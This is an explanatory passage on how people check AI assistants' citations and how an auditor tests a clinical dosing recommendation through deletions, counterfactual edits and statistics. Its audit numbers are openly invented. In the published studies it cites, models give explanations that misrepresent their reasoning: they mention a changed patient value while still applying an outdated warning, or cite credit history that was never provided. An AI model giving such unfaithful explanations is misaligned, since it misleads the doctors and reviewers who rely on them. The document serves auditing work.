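### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers call it overreliance when people follow an AI system's wrong advice. Adding explanations has often failed to reduce it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and many explanations don't make checking much easier than doing the task alone.

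The paper tested this by having lay people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, half of the 340 participants saw the AI's explanation as a highlight and half saw it in writing. The researchers predicted that people would follow wrong advice less often with the highlight, because it takes less effort to understand. Across the paper's five experiments, the difficulty of both the task and the explanation affected overreliance.

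A highlighted route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. A doctor can easily read a highlighted sentence in a guideline, but still has to know whether the guideline is current and applies to the patient.

Applied to the dose example, with invented times, the account gives quite different results for different links:

| Link | Time to check with the link | Time to check without it |
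|---|---|---|
| The value of 28 in the lab report | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| The passage about the threshold of 30 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |
| The full 60-page guideline | 19 minutes | 20 minutes |

The first two links save the doctor most of the work, but the third saves only the minute it takes to find the document. All three would count as correct citations in an audit, as long as the guideline contains the rule.

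Whether the doctor checks also depends on how likely a mistake seems. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the check reveals an error × cost of missing the error > cost of checking

Suppose the doctor expects 2% of such claims to be wrong and would spend 100 minutes to prevent one error. A check is then worth up to 2 minutes, so the doctor would open the lab report and the passage but not search the full guideline. If the assistant improves and the doctor expects only 0.5% of claims to be wrong, a check is worth 30 seconds, and the doctor will open only the lab report. Total errors will fall, but the doctor will miss any that remain in the guideline claim.

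By this reasoning, people who seldom open links are not necessarily careless. The lay participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment made up their own questions, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Doctors and lawyers have much more to lose, so they may check more often. But their sources also take longer to check. A lawyer has to open each case, understand it, find out whether it still has authority, and compare it with the claim. Longer answers add to this work. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

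*Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* gives some idea of how long professionals take to check a model's answers. Four models answered background questions for reviews of medical evidence within seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking the answers took between 10 and 60 minutes per review. Three of the models gave no citations even when asked, so these times mostly reflect checking without links. The study doesn't show how much time good links would have saved.

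*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, show where sources contradict each other, and keep the effort of checking low. Such links would make the guideline passage as easy to open as the lab value. The paper proposes this approach but does not test it. A doctor who reads only the linked passage could still miss an exception elsewhere in the guideline.

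Making links easier to check also can't reveal an influence that has no link, such as the insurer's notice. A line stating that the model is much less likely to give this advice without the notice would take seconds to read. None of these experiments tested whether a doctor who saw such a line would question the recommendation.

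## How would an auditor test one recommendation from start to finish?

Suppose a doctor questions the assistant's advice to lower the patient's dose, and the hospital asks an auditor what the advice was based on. The hospital runs an open model, so the auditor can compute probabilities as well as generate new answers. All the audit results for this patient are invented.

### Record, claims and support

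The auditor checks the archived files against their hashes, then loads the saved context into the same version of the model with the same settings. Without changing anything, the auditor runs the model 100 times, and it recommends a lower dose in 97 of the answers. If only 55 answers had recommended a lower dose, the doctor would have received one of two answers that the assistant gives about equally often, and the auditor could not have explained from any file why the doctor received that one.

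The original answer contains the four claims listed at the start. The auditor ignores the assistant's citations, reads the files, and finds that they support claims 1 to 3. For claim 4, the recommendation, a clinician has to confirm that it follows from the files, and someone has to read the full guideline in case the excerpt (C) omits an exception. In this case, the excerpt omits none. The auditor also learns that the discharge letter (B) copied its kidney value from the lab report (A), so the hospital has only one measurement.

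### Deleting files

For the first three claims, the auditor keeps the original wording and computes leave-one-out scores. As in the earlier examples, claim 1 depends on having either A or B, and removing C hardly affects claim 2. Removing the medication list (D) lowers claim 3's log-probability by 3.10.

Keeping the answer's wording fixed would give a misleading result for claim 4, because the sentences before it already repeat what the files say. So the model writes 100 new answers under each condition. A reviewer who doesn't know which files were missing then sorts the answers by whether they lower the dose, keep it or do neither.

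| Files removed | Answers that lower the dose, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 97 |
| Lab report (A) | 96 |
| Discharge letter (B) | 97 |
| A and B | 12 |
| Guideline excerpt (C) | 94 |
| Medication list (D) | 61 |
| Insurer's notice (E) | 95 |

The recommendation depends on having a kidney value, which either A or B can supply. It hardly depends on the guideline excerpt, presumably because the model learned the rule in training. The insurer's notice has no visible effect.

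### Editing what the files say

Deleting the kidney value shows what the assistant does without it. But an assistant that lowered the dose whenever it received any kidney value, high or low, could produce the same table. To rule this out, the auditor has to change the value and see whether the advice changes.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) draws the same distinction in experiments on dialogues. Blocking a model's access to an earlier value showed that the value mattered. To test whether the value's content decided the answer, the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of it with the representation of a different value. The share of answers giving the new value rose from 9–12% to 58–67%. Random changes of the same size and other controls weakened the model's preference for the original value but did not reverse it.

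Replacing a detail in the input is not always a more sensitive test than deleting it. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries, gives an example in which the source states a duration of six years. Replacing this with four years correctly separated a summary that kept the figure from one that said "several years", while deleting the figure did not. Across the whole benchmark, though, deletion did about as well as replacement.

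The auditor has to change a fact everywhere it appears in the record. If the lab report's 28 becomes 58 and the discharge letter mentions "severely reduced kidney function", that phrase has to change too. Otherwise, the test would show how the assistant handles contradictory files. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) therefore allows several changes to a medical case when the case repeats a fact.

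Editing the full files is also better than editing a short summary of them. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changed single vital signs and demographic details in 1,001 intensive-care notes and used a file-comparison program to check that nothing else had changed. On average across eight models, edits to vital signs reversed 22% of predictions about whether the patient would die when the note was a short template, and 4% when it was the full note.

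Before running each edit, the auditor writes down the expected result. Sometimes this is an exact number, as in an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubles a calculated dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In this audit, changing the patient's kidney value from 28 to 58 should lead the assistant to keep the standard dose. Lowering the guideline threshold to 20 should do the same, because 28 would then be above it. Raising the threshold to 40 should leave the advice unchanged, but would test whether the assistant reports the new number.

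The insurer's notice says that the patient's plan pays part of the cost of medicines. Changing this to the full cost should make no difference. The auditor tries both versions of the notice with each of the other edits:

| Other files | Notice: plan pays part | Notice: plan pays all |
|---|---|---|
| As saved | 97 | 95 |
| Kidney value of 58 in A and B | 24 | 4 |
| Threshold of 20 in C | 33 | 14 |

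*(Answers that lower the dose, out of 100.)*

The recommendation usually reverses when it should, so the assistant is responding to both the kidney value and the threshold. The guideline excerpt seemed unimportant when the auditor deleted it, but changing its content strongly affects the recommendation.

The notice about partial payment also affects the advice, but it can barely raise the number of reductions with the original files because nearly every answer already lowers the dose. The notice raises the number of unjustified reductions from 4 to 24 when the kidney value is 58, and from 14 to 33 when the threshold is 20. This patient would almost certainly have received the same advice without the notice, but a patient with healthier kidneys might not have. The hospital should keep such notices out of the assistant's context and review its past advice to patients above the threshold.

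In the last row, 14 answers with the harmless version of the notice lower the dose even though the threshold is now 20, compared with 4 when the kidney value is 58. The model may also sometimes be applying the threshold of 30 it learned in training, which would be a problem if the guideline changed.

### Published audits that edit the inputs

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) published the closest match to the kidney edit in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*. They wrote 467 questions from published prescribing rules, and in 183 of these they changed a fact about the patient to make a rule start or stop applying. The 28 models tested averaged 63.6% accuracy on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on the edited ones. They were right 57.7% of the time when the rule applied, but only 37.1% when it no longer did.

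In one question, a man has a kidney value of 52, and the rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol below 30. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, noted the value and at one point concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but it still chose tramadol as its answer. When models kept a warning that no longer applied, their explanations mentioned the changed fact 85.6% of the time. A doctor who saw the correct kidney value in the explanation could easily assume that the model had applied it.

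The tramadol question doesn't state the rule, so a model has to recall it and apply it. Small models, at least, can struggle even when given the guideline. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 cases with the relevant guideline passages, along with a version of each case edited so that the recommended action should change. Qwen3.5-9B got both versions right only 35% of the time. Additional training on decision rules from other guidelines raised this to 51%.

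*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' urgency ratings change with details that should make no difference, including insurance. It told the models to ignore such details, then added one phrase at a time to 352 records of children in an emergency department. Adding that the patient had commercial insurance changed Qwen2.5-7B's rating in 19.9% of cases, and adding that the patient had no insurance changed it in 19.6%. Both phrases mostly made the rating less urgent, so much of the effect may come from adding any such line, whatever it says. This is a good reason for an auditor to change the wording of the insurer's notice as well as remove it.

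Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should matter, because a model that ignores all additions would look perfectly fair. A version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained for triage changed its rating in 8.5% of cases when the added fact was commercial insurance and in 5.7% when it was no insurance. It raised the urgency in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications. Each model received each application twice, once with data about its actual neighborhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and once with data about a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. The largest gap in denial rates was for Llama-3.1-8B on applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. It denied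 54.7% of them with the actual neighborhood data and 34.0% with the substituted data. The substitution also slightly changed the neighborhood's relative income, so the minority share may not account for the entire gap.

The stated reasons changed as well. One model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for the minority neighborhoods in 7 of 15 comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit information. The neighborhood data affected how often the model gave this reason but was not evidence for it. An audit of only Mistral-7B's decisions, which hardly differed between the two versions, would have missed that it gave an average of 3.47 reasons per denial for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, compared with 2.56 for White ones.

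A hiring audit had a similar problem with a decision that stayed the same when the inputs changed. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked only for a decision, the model shortlisted every version of the résumé every time.

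### Reading the results

Each file can be supportive or not, and influential or not, for each claim:

| Result for a file and a claim | Explanations that remain possible | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and influential (the kidney value and claim 4) | The model applied the rule correctly, or it uses a different cutoff that gives the same answer here | Try values just above and below the threshold, such as 31 and 29 |
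| Supported, with no measured influence (deleting C, for claim 2) | The model knows the fact from training, another file repeats it, an earlier sentence in the answer carries it, or the test was too small | Edit the content, remove copies together, and generate new answers |
| Influential without support (the notice and claim 4, at a kidney value of 58) | The model is using an improper reason or misreading the file, the auditor has overlooked some support, or the edit changed something else | Have a clinician reread the file, repeat the test with a harmless rewording, and report a fault if the effect remains |
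| Neither (the notice and claim 1) | The file is irrelevant, or it matters only in combination with another file or in a closer case | Usually nothing, but test files that could plausibly bias the advice in a closer case |

A finding of "no measured influence" always depends on the test the auditor runs. The guideline excerpt moves from the second row to the first once the auditor edits it, and the notice measurably affects claim 4 only when the other files no longer justify a lower dose.

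The last row is normal for a single file, since most files have nothing to do with most claims. A claim that no file supports or influences is more serious, because the model may have learned it in training or made it up. The auditor should check the claim against an outside source, and the doctor shouldn't act on it until then.

### When the answers vary

An auditor who compared one answer with the notice and one without it could easily mistake random variation for influence. Repeating each condition makes it possible to estimate the difference and its uncertainty. If the shares of answers that lower the dose are p₁ and p₂, with n answers in each condition, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

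(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

At a kidney value of 58, the notice's effect is 20 percentage points, give or take 9, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With the original files, the effect is 2 points, give or take 5, so the auditor can report that any effect in those files is small, but not that it is zero.

The audit compares 11 altered conditions with the original. If none of the changes had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would still be about 43%. The auditor should therefore retest any surprising result with fresh answers.

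A model can give different answers to the same input even when it always picks the most probable token, so an auditor would first check whether its recommendation is stable. Aljohani and colleagues ran each case five times and excluded one model because it gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7% of cases.

The order of the files may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage. They found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as the largest demographic effect they measured. They conclude that an audit certifies only the format and wording it tests. The hospital's auditor should keep the order fixed within each comparison, then repeat the main comparisons with the files in another order.

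### From one case to the whole system

A hundred answers about one patient show how the assistant handles that patient. To estimate how often it fails in general, the auditor needs a random sample of all its recommendations and a definition of failure set in advance. For example, a case could fail if the files don't support the advice or if editing an irrelevant notice changes the advice.

Suppose 100 such cases contain no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

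p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so the failure rate could still be about 3% at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 cases, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 cases without a failure. A single failure in 100 raises the limit to about 4.7%.

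The limit for a particular group of patients can be much higher. If only 10 of the 100 cases have kidney values near the threshold, finding no failures among them is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in that group.

The calculation also assumes that the audit detects every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly warns that a count of zero in a drug trial means little unless researchers looked thoroughly. If the auditor's tests catch only half of the failures, the true failure rate could still be about 6% after a clean result in 100 cases. An audit that tested the notice only in patients with very weak kidneys would miss the fault found here, however many cases it covered.

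### Whether the guideline is right

The audit takes the contents of the files as given. It can't show that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood, or that a threshold of 30 is the best one. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, points out that guidelines also go out of date because revising them means convening many experts. The paper describes a patient whose need for the drug furosemide came from a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, followed the guidelines and raised the dose of furosemide when it should have lowered it. An auditor could still have found that wrong answer well supported by the guidelines and responsive to every edit.
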